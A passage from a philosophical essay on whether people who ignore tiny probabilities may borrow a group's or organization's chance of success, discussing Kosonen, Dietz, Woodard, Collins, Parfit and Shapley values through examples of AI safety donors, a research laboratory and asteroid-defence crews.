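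This is a fair answer to the charge of vanity, but the asteroid still hits. Every crew can foresee this and would prefer that they all launch together. A threshold also doesn't forbid anyone to organize the crews. A crew member with a 1 in 100 chance of persuading all the crews to obey a single commander has nearly a 1 in 100 chance of saving the Earth, which is about ten times the threshold. People who accept different answers for groups and individuals therefore have a strong reason to create groups that can act.

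### When distant planets change the answer

If people count everyone's chances together, as in the second reading of Collective Difference-Making, then what one person should do can depend on strangers they will never affect. This violates Separability, the principle that a choice between two local options shouldn't depend on distant events that neither option can influence.

Suppose the Earth has one crew and no other planet is in danger. The crew's chance of stopping the asteroid is 1 in 10,000, so with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 it should stay at home. Now suppose the crew finds out that 49,999 inhabited planets in another galaxy each have an asteroid approaching and one crew with the same chance of stopping it. If every crew tries, at least one planet will probably survive. Collective Difference-Making then seems to require the Earth's crew to launch, although its rocket, target and chance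 of success are unchanged.

If the crew ignores the other planets, its choice no longer depends on them. But if every crew does this, they all stay home and probably no planet survives. Kosonen finds that, in general, the fewer agents a person takes into account, the more Each-We Dilemmas they face with the rest. But if they take enough agents into account, they may hardly ever ignore a small chance, and then the threshold serves no purpose. It is also hard to decide where to draw the boundary for organizations, since many of them overlap.

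Kosonen doesn't regard the loss of Separability as decisive. Jeffrey Russell has shown that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance, the principle that supports Rio's second project, so other theories have to give something up too. But Russell's proof uses cases in which the distant and local outcomes are correlated, and a distant event's relevance is less surprising when it is evidence about what will happen nearby. The asteroids are independent, so the Earth's crew learns nothing about its own chance from the news from the other planets, which arguably makes this violation of Separability worse.

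The crew must also estimate how many others are making similar choices, and it may have no idea. Suppose it thinks there is a 1 in a million chance that the universe contains an enormous number of crews like itself. Ignoring that possibility leaves the crew with few others to count, which seems to justify ignoring it, but taking it seriously gives the crew a great many others to count, which seems to justify taking it seriously. Kosonen also leaves open whether the others must be facing similar choices, whether enough of them must actually go ahead, and what to do if they disagree about the probabilities.

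### One agent with many small choices

The crews in the asteroid case could be strangers and still face the dilemma, and Collective Difference-Making would still imply that they should do the same thing. An organization helps because it can make a decision that no single crew can. If one space agency commands all 50,000 crews, it can order a mass launch with a 99.3% chance of success, which is far above its threshold.

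The agency would still go wrong if it considered each order separately, because no single launch adds more than a 1 in 10,000 chance. Defenders of thresholds can answer that an agent should judge together the similar choices it makes over time, and shouldn't ignore the individual chances if their total is above the threshold. According to Kosonen, this view is held by both Monton, who argues for thresholds in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), and the philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith, who thinks that people may use them but don't have to.

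The one-mile drive shows why this is sensible. A driver who considers each mile separately and ignores chances below 1 in 10 million would never wear a seat belt. After 500 miles, the driver would have passed up a 1 in 2 million reduction in risk, which is above the threshold. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* recommends judging the habit as a whole, since the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100.

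The post applies the same reasoning to groups, so that a $10 gift counts if it is part of a trillion-dollar human effort that noticeably reduces the risk. A commenter accepts the reasoning for one driver but not for humanity. A driver who finds an excuse not to wear a seat belt today can use the same excuse tomorrow, so he has a reason to adopt a policy now. A donor has far less influence over what other donors will do. The reply to the Overcoming Bias post, that many people's efforts can supply the repetition one person's life lacks, has the same problem, because those people don't decide as one agent.

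The commenter is right that these cases differ, but even if we judge each person's life as a whole, small risks can still add up across people. Suppose everyone on Earth skips an easy precaution against a 1 in 2 million lifetime risk of death. If people can ignore risks below 1 in a million, each person can ignore this one, and about 4,000 of the world's 8 billion people die.

If a foundation is one agent, Monton and Smith's principle applies to its grants directly. Suppose it makes 2,000 similar grants, each with an independent 1 in 2 million chance of averting a catastrophe. With a threshold of 1 in a million, every grant would fall below the threshold if the board considered it separately. Together they have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, so the board should count them all. It can reach this answer without Collective Difference-Making and without considering strangers on other planets.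 If the grants' chances are strongly correlated, their combined chance may be much lower.

The principle also assumes that an agent can commit itself to later choices. Suppose each year's grants add a 1 in 5 million chance of success. Ten years of grants would add up to a 1 in 500,000 chance, which passes the threshold. But if the board will lose interest after four years, the total is only 1 in 1.25 million, and the programme falls short of the threshold from the start. A written policy or a protected endowment can therefore affect whether the foundation should start the programme.

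Commitment has dangers of its own for anyone with a threshold, as one of Kosonen's cases shows. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that a laboratory will one day ask the foundation to support an experiment. The experiment would have a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of doing a trivial amount of good. If the request came, the board would refuse. But suppose it writes a binding policy in advance. The probability of a disaster under a policy of accepting is

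0.002 × 0.4 = 0.0008,

which is below the threshold, so the board ignores it. The probability of the trivial benefit is 0.0012, which is above the threshold, so the board counts it. Accepting then looks better than refusing, however bad the disaster would be. A board can protect itself by keeping the right to reconsider, but its long-term plans are then less binding, and it has less reason to count ten years of grants together.

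The principle covers choices that belong to the foundation, such as an officer's approval of a grant on its behalf. Someone deciding whether to work there, or whether to give it $10,000, is making a private choice, which the principle groups with that person's other similar choices and not with the foundation's grants. Grouping private choices this way is enough to put some people above a threshold of 1 in a million. An applicant who has a 1 in 2 million chance of making a difference in one job, and expects to hold five such jobs in a career, has a total chance of about 1 in 400,000. Kosonen's donor would still fall far short, with a total chance of only 1 in 250 million after giving $10,000 every year for 40 years.

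## May a member act on the organization's probability instead of their own?

A donor or job applicant who wants to borrow an organization's chance of success needs an argument that connects the organization's reasons to their own. For the invented laboratory, which has 200 safety researchers and a 1 in 500 chance of averting a catastrophe, the argument has three steps.

1. The laboratory has a strong reason to do its safety work, because a 1 in 500 chance is far above a threshold of 1 in a million.
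2. When a group has a reason to do something, its members inherit a reason to do their parts.
3. Each researcher therefore has a reason that rests on the laboratory's 1 in 500 chance, even if their own marginal chance is below the threshold.

Philosophers call an inherited reason a group-based reason. Kosonen mentions these reasons as a possible justification for Collective Difference-Making, the principle that people should consider the group's chance. Anyone who thinks a laboratory can be an agent will probably accept the first step. The inheritance step is harder to defend because it needs an account of when members inherit a reason and how strong that reason is.

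### Doing one's part when others won't

*What We Together Ought to Do* (Dietz 2016) argues that groups have reasons of their own. In one of its examples, two people shoot an innocent victim. Either bullet would have been fatal, and each person would have fired whatever the other did. Neither person's choice changed whether the victim died, but together they killed someone. Dietz thinks the best explanation of what went wrong is that the pair had a strong reason not to shoot. For Dietz, a group can be any set of people who could agree on a plan and carry it out, so it may be much less organized than Pettit's group agents.

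The obvious account of inheritance is what Dietz calls the Simple Principle: if a group ought to do something, each member ought to do their part. This fails when others don't cooperate. Suppose two people ought to paint a house together, and one is supposed to mix the paint. If the other walks away and the house is too big for one person to paint, mixing the paint is pointless.

In a more serious case, a million lives are at risk, and two people, here called Nora and Omar, each choose between two actions. Jedenheim Edling (2019) calls this case Impending Disaster in *Dietz on Group-Based Reasons*.

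| | Omar does A | Omar does B |
|---|---|---|
| Nora does A | 100 people saved | everyone dies |
| Nora does B | everyone dies | everyone saved |

They ought to do B together. But suppose Omar is going to do A whatever Nora does. Nora can then save 100 people by doing A, or nobody by doing B. The Simple Principle implies that she should do B.

A defender might say that Nora has only some reason to do B, which she should weigh against the 100 lives. Dietz tests this reply by measuring a reason's strength in lives saved. Nora and Omar together have a reason of strength 1,000,000 to do B. If Nora's group-based reason is one thousandth as strong, its strength is 1,000, compared with 100 for her reason to do A. The reply therefore still implies that she should do B and let 100 people die for nothing.

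Using a smaller fraction avoids the problem only until more lives are at stake. If the fraction is one millionth, Nora's group-based reason has a strength of 1 and she rightly does A, but with a billion lives at risk, that reason would have a strength of 1,000 again. With Kosonen's 12 trillion future people at stake, even one billionth of the group's reason outweighs saving 100 people. With the 10^52 people in some estimates of the future, the fraction would have to be below 1 in 10^50 for saving 100 people to outweigh the group-based reason.

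This is awkward for the people whom borrowing is supposed to help, because they adopted a threshold to keep vast stakes from dictating their choices, and those stakes now count among their group's reasons. A mugger would no longer need to offer Pascal even a tiny chance of anything. He could describe something wonderful that Pascal and a stranger could do together, while admitting that the stranger will certainly refuse. Dietz considers capping the strength of a group-based reason, but objects that a cap would be ad hoc and any particular limit arbitrary.

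### Woodard's voter

The philosopher Christopher Woodard long argued that a person can have reason to do their part even when others refuse. In his 2008 book, quoted in Lawlor's *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation* (2009), he says such a reason comes from the consequences of a pattern of actions of which the person's own action is "merely a part".

Woodard (2017), in *Three Conceptions of Group-Based Reasons*, gives the example of Sereeta, who votes for the Purple Party because it would form the best government, though she knows that it will lose and that her vote will influence nobody. Woodard thinks she has a group-based reason to do her part because the electorate could elect the party, even though it won't. Many philosophers would say she has made a mistake. Some of them think there are group-based reasons only where the group acts as an agent, and others only where enough people will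 in fact do their parts.

Woodard supports this with a case in which doing one's part is no burden and achieves nothing. Paddy and Compo would benefit the environment if together they cut their emissions by 200 grams. But whenever Paddy cuts his by 100 grams, Compo raises his own by 100. Woodard suggests that Paddy may still have a reason to cut his emissions. He concedes that readers may not share this intuition. He also points out that buyers in a market are often in a similar position, since someone else will burn the petrol they don't buy.

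Woodard recognizes that doing one's part alone can be reckless. Driving on the other side of the road might be a good practice if everyone adopted it, but it is deadly for one driver alone. He answers that people also have act-based reasons, which depend on the effects of their own actions, and that the driver has such a reason to stay in the usual lane. This answer works only if the act-based reason is stronger than the reason to do one's part, and in Impending Disaster it isn't once enough lives are at stake.

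*Pattern-Based Reasons and Disaster* (Dietz 2023) reports that this argument changed Woodard's mind. In his 2019 book, *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*, Woodard holds that a person has a reason to do their part only if the others needed would cooperate. A review of the book adds that he tentatively limits such reasons to patterns that amount to practices, such as keeping promises, and admits that he has no independent rationale for the limit. Under the cooperation requirement, Sereeta no longer has a reason to do her part, but a researcher whose 199 colleagues come to work every day still does.

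### When everyone else does their part

Dietz's own principle also requires cooperation. Under this principle, if a group has a reason to do something, and will do it if a certain member does their part, then that member has a reason to do their part. In Impending Disaster, the principle gives Nora no reason to do B when Omar does A, because the two of them won't do B together whatever she chooses.

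Dietz says "a reason" because members can have stronger reasons of their own. Suppose two people are about to rescue two strangers when one of the rescuers learns that her child is in danger elsewhere. As a group they should perhaps save the strangers, but she should save her child.

Jedenheim Edling objects with a version of the shooting case. Nora and Omar can each shoot the same person or hold their fire.

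| | Omar shoots | Omar holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nora shoots | victim dies | victim dies |
| Nora holds fire | victim dies | victim lives |

Suppose Omar will shoot. If Nora holds her fire, she and Omar will together have done something they had a reason not to do, since the victim dies and would have lived if neither had fired. Dietz's Principle covers reasons against acting as well as reasons for it, so it gives Nora a reason against holding her fire. But surely she has no such reason. The principle also gives her an equally strong reason against shooting, so the two cancel out. Jedenheim Edling replies that she shouldn't have had a reason against holding her fire in the first place.

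Dietz could say that members inherit only reasons for actions, but Jedenheim Edling finds it odd that they would not also inherit reasons against them. Another repair is to compare only the combinations that Nora can bring about, given what Omar will do. This solves the shooting case, but in Impending Disaster it implies that Nora inherits a reason to do A when Omar does A. The pair has no reason to do A together, since both should do B, so Nora has no such reason to inherit.

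The counterexample is convincing against the principle as Dietz states it. It is a weaker objection to borrowing, which needs only reasons in favour, and a borrower might accept the asymmetry. But the repair that compares what Nora can bring about doesn't help a borrower. It holds other people's choices fixed, which is how one calculates a marginal chance, so the researcher would end up with the number they wanted to avoid.

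### Why the inherited reason may change nothing

Dietz adds a rule against double-counting. Suppose someone can either help a friend save one person or save a different person alone. The helper's own act and the friends' joint act would save the same life, so the helper shouldn't count it twice and conclude that the joint rescue is better.

Dietz concludes from this rule that a group's general reasons to do good never change what a member ought to do, as long as the other members are willing to go along with the alternatives. If a good result of the group's action depends on a certain member, that member already has a personal reason to bring it about, and the group-based reason adds nothing. If the result doesn't depend on that member, the group will achieve it whatever the member does, so the group-based reason supports all the member's options equally.

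He mostly sets uncertainty aside, but the reasoning seems to apply to chances too. If all 100,000 of Kosonen's donors give to AI safety, they have a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. If one of them buys bednets instead, the others still have 99,999/100,000 of that chance. The donor's choice doesn't affect this portion, so it can't favour either option. The choice affects only the remaining 1 in 10 billion, which is the donor's marginal chance.

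A donor with a threshold might answer that nothing is double-counted, because they have already set their personal reason to zero and only the group-based reason remains. But they would have to explain why a difference of 1 in 10 billion is negligible when the donor makes it and not when the group does. Collective Difference-Making would explain this, since it requires adding up everyone's chances before applying the threshold. The donor would then be assuming the principle that group-based reasons were meant to justify.

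Kosonen also considers a justification that doesn't rely on inheritance. The philosopher Julia Nefsky argues that a person can help cause a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still fail to happen because too few people contribute. A gift to AI safety could count as this kind of help. But that doesn't settle how strong a reason the donor has to help, or whether that reason outweighs 2.5 lives.

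### Too many rescuers

Cooperation doesn't solve the problem of vast stakes either. In an example from Parfit that Dietz (2023) discusses, someone can join a team that is about to save 100 miners. If this person declines, somebody else will join and the team will still save the miners. This person could instead save ten other people alone. Someone who counts the team's 100 lives as a reason to join will let the ten die. A job applicant whom the laboratory could easily replace is in much the same position.

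Suppose the team is saving a vast number of people and the unneeded recruit could save 100 alone. If the strength of a group-based reason is proportional to the good the group does, then however small the proportion, the recruit should join the team rather than save the 100, provided the team is saving enough people.

Dietz's solution is a rule he calls Threshold Trumping. Act-based reasons above a certain weight always override group-based reasons, however important the group's work is. A group-based reason can override an act-based reason below that weight. He compares this to a card game in which a six of hearts or higher beats any club, and otherwise the higher card wins. He admits that the rule is somewhat ad hoc and draws an arbitrary line, but thinks this is acceptable if it lets him keep group-based reasons.

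The rule has worse results for a donor who also ignores small probabilities. Suppose group-based reasons outweigh saving fewer than ten lives, and saving ten lives with bednets costs about $40,000. A donor who ignores probabilities below 1 in a million would give $30,000 to AI safety because of the group, but would spend $50,000 on bednets because saving more than ten lives outweighs any group-based reason. The donor would keep choosing bednets until the gift reached $100 million, when their own chance of success would reach 1 in a million and they would choose AI safety again. Dietz didn't design the rule for such a donor, but it is hard to believe that gifts should switch back and forth in this way.

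### What members of organized groups owe

Dietz's groups can be loose sets of people, but Collins (2019), in *Beyond individualism*, starts from groups that bear duties themselves. On her account, such a group needs a way to make collective decisions, so a state or a company can qualify but a research field can't. When the group has a duty, its members have duties that derive from it. Collins's main example is powerful and wealthy states, whose citizens should help right the wrongs their state has done and get it to fulfil more of its duties. She also thinks individuals should signal that they are willing to coordinate with others where coordinating would do more good than acting separately. She suggests that these duties together could account for most of what people owe the world's poor.

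This applies better to a laboratory than to 100,000 unconnected donors. If the laboratory has a duty to test its models for dangerous abilities, an engineer there has a duty to help, and perhaps to complain when it skimps on testing. The engineer doesn't first have to calculate whether one more complaint has a better than 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

But a duty to increase how far a group fulfils its duties concerns the difference each member can make. If an engineer can improve the testing slightly, Collins's account gives them a reason to do so, but not one as strong as they would have if they could do all the testing themselves. Her account is also about existing members, and an applicant deciding whether to join has no membership duties yet.

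### Whose options are they?

A chance of making a difference is the gap in probability between two options. Kosonen's 1 in 100,000 is the gap between spending $1 billion on AI safety and spending none of it there. A funder who owns the billion can choose between those options, but a donor with $10,000 controls only their own gift, which changes the probability by 1 in 10 billion. The larger figure is correct, but the donor can't make the choice it measures. This objection applies even if the foundation is an agent with a reason to act on its own chance.

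The best reply is based on how people make decisions when they act for organizations. A grant officer reading an application asks what "we" should fund, not what to do with the officer's own savings. The officer compares the foundation's options and, with whatever approval is needed, decides for the foundation.

Blomberg and Petersson (2020) discuss a related question about groups that aren't agents. Perhaps a group can have an obligation only if it can ask what it ought to do and settle on an answer. One possible response is that a group does this when each member asks what the group ought to do. This may be enough for two people who can see each other and act at once, but asking the question doesn't give anyone control over the group. Kosonen's donor can conclude that all 100,000 donors should support AI safety and still have only $10,000 to give. The officer's reply works because the foundation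 has authorized the officer to choose for it.

Team reasoning, in which people choose their part in the best plan for the group, does not let every member act on the group's probability. In his paper on effective altruism, Dietz describes team reasoners who check whether others will do their parts, and who would never knowingly do less good than they could as individuals. Expected-value maximizers can easily accept the second condition, but a donor whose threshold favours bednets can accept it only by abandoning the team's plan.

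Evidential decision theory answers the objection in another way. On this theory, people should choose the option that gives the best expectations on the supposition that they choose it, whether or not their choice causes the results. Kosonen notes that a person's choice can be evidence about what similar people will choose. Suppose that if one donor gives, 9,999 similar donors will almost certainly give too, and that if this donor doesn't, they almost certainly won't. Giving then comes with an extra chance of

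10,000 × 0.0000000001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million.

That chance meets the threshold, and the donor hasn't borrowed it, because on this theory it belongs to the donor's own options. But most people who work for or fund an organization are not so alike. A donor's choice is little evidence of what the chief executive will do, and the laboratory's current staff have already made their choices. Kosonen accepts that evidential decision theory doesn't help where one person's choice is only weak evidence about the others'.

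### Counting the whole cost

Someone who rejects all these objections can still get the arithmetic wrong. An organization's chance of success comes from all its money and work together, so anyone who uses that chance must weigh it against all of that money and work. The first two rows of the table repeat Kosonen's figures.

| Chance | Cost | Lives saved by AI safety | Lives the same money saves with bednets | Advantage of AI safety |
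|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's (1 in 10 billion) | $10,000 | 1,200 | 2.5 | 480 times |
| Group's (1 in 100,000) | $1 billion | 120 million | 250,000 | 480 times |
| Group's (1 in 100,000) | $10,000 | 120 million | 2.5 | 48 million times |

The last row combines the whole group's chance of success with one donor's cost, so it overstates the value of the gift by a factor of 100,000, the number of donors. If each donor took credit for saving 120 million lives, together they would take credit for 12 trillion. They would save that many if the catastrophe were certain without their money and impossible with it.

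The mistake can reverse a decision even without a threshold. Suppose a donor cares only about the 8 billion people now alive. The group's billion dollars would save 80,000 of them in expectation through AI safety, or 250,000 through bednets. The donor's $10,000 would save 0.8 people through AI safety, or 2.5 through bednets. Bednets are about three times better in both cases. But someone who compares the group's 80,000 for AI safety with the donor's 2.5 for bednets will conclude that AI safety is 32,000 times better.

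Job applicants can make the same mistake. If each of the invented laboratory's 200 researchers could have saved 100 lives by earning and donating instead, together they give up the chance to save 20,000 lives for the laboratory's 1 in 500 chance of success. An applicant who compares that whole chance with only the 100 lives they could save themselves overstates their return by a factor of 200, even if they would add as much as the average researcher. If they would add only a tenth of that, because someone nearly as good would otherwise take the job, they overstate it by a factor of 2,000.

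Comparing the organization's whole chance of success with its whole cost avoids this error, but it assesses only the organization as a whole. It can show that a laboratory is worth running without showing whether the laboratory needs a 201st researcher.

A member could borrow the organization's chance only to decide whether the possibility is too small to consider, and then use their own marginal chance and cost to decide how much it is worth. Kosonen's donor would consider the catastrophe because the group's chance is above the threshold, but would value the gift at 1,200 lives, not 120 million. Borrowing in this way can bring a possibility above the threshold, but it doesn't make a small contribution more valuable. It still depends on Collective Difference-Making or something close to it, because Dietz's principle gives no reason to apply the threshold to the group's chance.

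### Before and after joining

Much of the case for acting on the laboratory's reasons still applies to someone who already works there. Like a foundation with many grants, the laboratory can judge all its safety tests together. A researcher whose job is to run those tests is choosing on the laboratory's behalf, so they shouldn't skip one because it has only a 1 in 50 million chance of averting a catastrophe.

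Members can also inherit reasons unrelated to the probability of success. Dietz's double-counting rule removes only reasons that the member and the group share. Suppose a foundation has promised a research team ten years of funding. The foundation made the promise, not the officer, so the officer's reason to help keep it doesn't duplicate a personal reason and can change what the officer ought to do.

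Other reasons can still outweigh such reasons. Dietz discusses a case from the philosopher David Copp in which an outlaw group has taken a prime minister's child hostage. Copp suggests that the government ought to refuse the outlaws' demands while the prime minister, as a parent, ought to meet them. Critics disagree about how much the prime minister's official duties matter here. A researcher who discovers that their laboratory's work is making a catastrophe more likely has a more ordinary reason to stop doing their part.

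An applicant has no part to carry out yet. The laboratory hasn't authorized them to decide anything, they have promised it nothing, and they owe it none of the duties that Collins describes. Counting the applicant as a member of a looser group, such as everyone who could work on AI safety, wouldn't change this. Dietz allows groups that have never acted together, but this group has made no decision for the applicant to carry out, and its chance of success still isn't the difference between accepting the job and refusing it. The applicant should therefore compare what they would add at the laboratory with what they would do elsewhere. The same applies to a donor considering a first gift.

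Staying is also a private choice. A researcher who has faithfully run the laboratory's tests for five years may ask whether to resign. The answer depends on what the laboratory would lose, what the researcher would do next, and any promises the researcher still has to keep. If the researcher stays, running the tests remains part of the job.

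## Which group's chance counts when groups overlap?

A researcher who runs tests at the invented laboratory also belongs to a team, to the field of AI safety and to humanity. Each of these groups has a different chance of averting a catastrophe, so anyone reasoning from a group's chance must say which group they mean. In the table, the team's chance is four times the average share of the laboratory's chance, and the figures for the field and humanity are invented.

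| Whose chance | Size | Passes 1 in 1 million? | Passes 1 in 10,000? | Passes 1 in 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher's marginal chance | 1 in 2 million | no | no | no |
| A team of four | 1 in 25,000 | yes | no | no |
| The laboratory | 1 in 500 | yes | yes | no |
| The field | 1 in 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| Humanity | 1 in 10 | yes | yes | yes |

A researcher who is free to choose the group can pass any of these thresholds by naming a larger group. This also works for causes with much worse odds. On Kosonen's figures, a group needs $500 billion to have a 1 in a million chance of averting extinction from a pandemic, so a donor with $10,000 could name the taxpayers of Europe, who could raise that much. Naming a larger group fails only when the members' chances are so strongly correlated that extra people add almost nothing, as when a googolplex of people face the same mugger.

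People can also choose a smaller group to excuse themselves from doing something. A researcher who is tired of the job and has a threshold of 1 in 10,000 could reason from the team's chance, which is below it, and feel justified in resigning. A threshold gives people no guidance if they can choose whether they meet it.

### Two foundations that merge on paper

Suppose two foundations each have an independent 1 in 1.5 million chance of averting a catastrophe, and both boards ignore chances below 1 in a million. Both should turn the work down. If they then merge into one charity, its chance is about 1 in 750,000, and it should fund the work both boards refused. Conversely, if a foundation with a 1 in 600,000 chance splits in half for tax reasons, each half has a 1 in 1.2 million chance and should close its programme.

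Whether this makes sense depends on what the merger does. If one board now controls all the money, it can choose between funding both programmes and funding neither, which neither of the old boards could do. Those options differ by 1 in 750,000. But if the two boards still meet separately under a shared name, nobody has gained an option, so the merger should change nothing. The boards could also have gained the same option without merging, by making a binding agreement that both would fund the work.

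Even a real merger gives a job applicant no new options. Unless the merger changes how the charity works, one more grant officer adds as much to the merged charity as they would have added to the foundation they would otherwise have joined.

### Who belongs to the group?

Collins's *The Tripartite Model* (2019) sorts groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. Collectives, such as the United Kingdom, have a way to make decisions as a group, and Collins thinks only these groups can bear duties for that reason. The members of a coalition share a goal and are disposed to work together towards it, but they have no way to make decisions as a group. Her example is conservatives in Britain and America who want to defend liberal democracy. Any other set of agents is a combination.

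If only group agents count, the researcher can't appeal to the field's chance or humanity's, but can still choose between the team's and the laboratory's. On Collins's account, a group can easily qualify as a collective, and one collective can be part of another, as the House of Commons is part of the United Kingdom. Four researchers who vote on their experiments could therefore be a collective within the laboratory. Counting only group agents also doesn't help with the 50,000 unconnected crews who could each try to stop one asteroid. Together they aren't an agent, so each crew would consider only its own 1 in 10,000 chance and wouldn't try.

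Kosonen mentions a wider limit, under which people count if they share a collective endeavour with the person deciding. It draws on the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who says that jointly acting groups consist of individuals "who intend to contribute to a collective end". The crews can count one another if they all intend to help save the Earth.

The difficulty is how broadly to describe the end. The researcher's team wants to find flaws in one model, the laboratory wants its models to be safe, the field wants to avert an AI catastrophe, and nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. Each broader description brings in a larger group, so the researcher can again pick whichever group passes the threshold. The limit also leaves out an engineer who works at the laboratory only for the salary, though the laboratory's chance of success may depend on that engineer. It probably leaves out people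 not yet born, too. Kosonen warns that if people consider only the choices of humans now alive, they may end up in an Each-We Dilemma with future generations.

The widest of the three limits counts everyone whose chances bear on the same outcome, whatever their motives, including the crews, rival laboratories and future generations. But it requires some idea of who is an agent, and Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems are agents.

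Kosonen's Asteroid 2 case, in which many planets each have one asteroid and one crew, is a problem for all three limits. With 50,000 planets, the crews would save five on average if they all launched.

| Who counts | One asteroid, 50,000 unconnected crews | One asteroid and one crew on each of 50,000 planets |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the same group agent | stay at home | stay at home |
| People who share an aim | launch, if all mean to save the Earth | stay at home, unless saving inhabited planets is a single aim |
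| Everyone whose chance bears on the same outcome | launch | stay at home, unless "at least one planet survives" is a single outcome |

The crews can escape the second dilemma by describing the aim or the outcome more broadly, but so can the researcher and the donor. The crews could also count every agent everywhere, but that would violate Separability, and the threshold might then rule nothing out.

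To apply a wide limit, people also need information they rarely have. Suppose a neglected line of research offers each person who takes it up a 1 in 50 million chance of averting a catastrophe. If 100 people could take it up, their total chance is about 1 in 500,000. If only ten of them will, it is 1 in 5 million. With a threshold of 1 in a million, the group's chance is high enough if we count everyone who faces the choice, but not if we count only those who go ahead. Kosonen leaves open which group to count. Companies and governments keep some of their safety work secret, so a researcher may not know either number.

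A researcher who followed evidential decision theory would not have to pick a group because, as Kosonen notes, other agents would count in proportion to how similar they are to the person deciding. If the researcher's choice makes each of 1,000 strangers one percentage point more likely to choose the same way, the strangers count as ten extra people. But the researcher would have to estimate that one percentage point with little evidence.

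Schwenkenbecher, in *The Epistemology of Group Duties*, doubts that sorting groups into three types can capture how messy social reality is, and proposes starting from what the members know. In one of her examples, two riders on a trail ride stop because a friend has had a bad fall. They don't need to work out what type of group they are before they help. This approach suits small groups whose members can see one another. On this approach, the crews might have a joint obligation if they know about one another and none if they don't, even though the asteroid is equally dangerous in both cases.

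Parfit came to think that the effects of what people do together never need separate consideration. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he had argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He withdrew the idea in *What We Together Do* (1988), a draft paper. He now held that when someone asks what they should do, other people's choices are part of the circumstances. He also held that a group's decision is nothing more than the decisions of its members. Parfit could hold this view because he counted every chance, however small. Someone who follows him but ignores chances below 1 in 1,000 would conclude that every crew should stay home.

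### When a funder and a laboratory claim the same success

Groups can also overlap because they need each other. Suppose only one laboratory could do a project, and only one foundation could fund it. Together they have a chance p of averting a catastrophe, but if either withdrew, the project's chance would be zero. Each can therefore truthfully say that its chance of making a difference is p. Adding their chances gives 2p, twice the chance that the project succeeds. If p is 1 in 500, the sum is 1 in 250.

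Both claims are correct because they compare the project with different alternatives, one without the foundation and the other without the laboratory. But adding them is a mistake, and it can change what someone with a threshold decides. If p is 1 in 1.5 million, the two chances add up to 1 in 750,000, which is above a threshold of 1 in a million, although nobody has that large a chance, alone or together. Anyone who adds up people's chances, as one reading of Collective Difference-Making requires, must check that the chances belong to separate attempts.

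Each claim also assumes that the other organization will do its part. If the foundation refuses, the laboratory's chance is zero, and vice versa. Parfit compares people in this position to people in a flat valley, where nobody can reach higher ground by moving alone.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides a joint result into shares that add up to the whole. Imagine the participants joining a project one at a time, in every possible order. A participant's share is the average amount they add when they join. In the formula given by Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, participant i's share is the sum, over every set S of other participants, of

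[|S|! × (n − 1 − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of participants, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the chance of success S would have by itself. A number followed by an exclamation mark is the product of the whole numbers from 1 up to that number (0! is 1). The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i, and the second is how much i then adds to the chance of success.

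Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Two participants who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- A participant who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two projects are combined, each participant's share is the sum of their shares in the separate projects.

The foundation and the laboratory can join in two orders. Whichever joins last adds p and the other adds nothing, so each gets p/2.

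Suppose a second foundation could also pay for the whole project. The project needs the laboratory and at least one foundation, and the three organizations can join in six different orders.

| Order of joining | Who adds p |
|---|---|
| Foundation A, Foundation B, laboratory | laboratory |
| Foundation B, Foundation A, laboratory | laboratory |
| Foundation A, laboratory, Foundation B | laboratory |
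| Foundation B, laboratory, Foundation A | laboratory |
| Laboratory, Foundation A, Foundation B | Foundation A |
| Laboratory, Foundation B, Foundation A | Foundation B |

The laboratory gets 4p/6, or 2p/3, and each foundation gets p/6. If p is 1 in 500, the laboratory's share is 1 in 750 and each foundation's is 1 in 3,000. The laboratory's chance of making a difference to the project, however, is the full 1 in 500, because the project can't succeed without it. Each foundation's chance is zero, because the other would pay if it didn't.

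### Should people decide by their shares?

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) argues that people should try to maximize their Shapley value instead of the difference they make. One argument is that counting only the difference each person makes can leave no one responsible for an achievement. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, and either would have done it without the other, so neither made a difference. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

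It treats blame the same way. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy an AI model and release it, and the first release does all the damage. Each can say that the others would have caused the damage anyway, but each still has a tenth of the blame. Dividing the blame seems fairer than blaming no one when several laboratories all excuse themselves by saying that their rivals would build dangerous AI regardless.

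Sempere also argues that shares help people coordinate. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. If both support the joint project, each makes a difference of 15, because the project needs both gifts. If they support separate projects, each makes a difference of only 10, but the total is 20 instead of 15. Comparing shares would lead them to choose the separate projects, since each person's share is 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one.

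But suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the joint project and can't get it back. Alice's share is still larger if she leaves, so she pays for her own project. The joint one fails, and the world gets 10 units instead of 15. Alice gets the best result by maximizing her share only if Bob maximizes his too. If they can talk before either pays, they can agree on the separate projects without calculating shares.

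Parfit rejected the "share-of-the-total" view in 1984 because he thought people should judge an act by the difference it makes compared with the alternatives. For example, once Foundation A has committed the money, Foundation B still has a share of p/6, but its grant would add nothing to the project, which is the hidden zero problem again. The grant might still do good by freeing Foundation A's money for other work, as 80,000 Hours points out about funding gaps in general, but p/6 doesn't measure that benefit.

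Comparing shares with a threshold can also lead someone to ignore a chance that is above it. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million, and a foundation and a laboratory are both necessary for a project with a 1 in 600,000 chance of success. Each can make a difference of 1 in 600,000 by taking part, which is above the threshold, but each one's share is only 1 in 1.2 million, which is below it. Shares don't help Kosonen's small donors either. If 100,000 identical donors together have a 1 in 100,000 chance, each one's share is 1 in 10 billion, the same as the marginal chance they were hoping to avoid.

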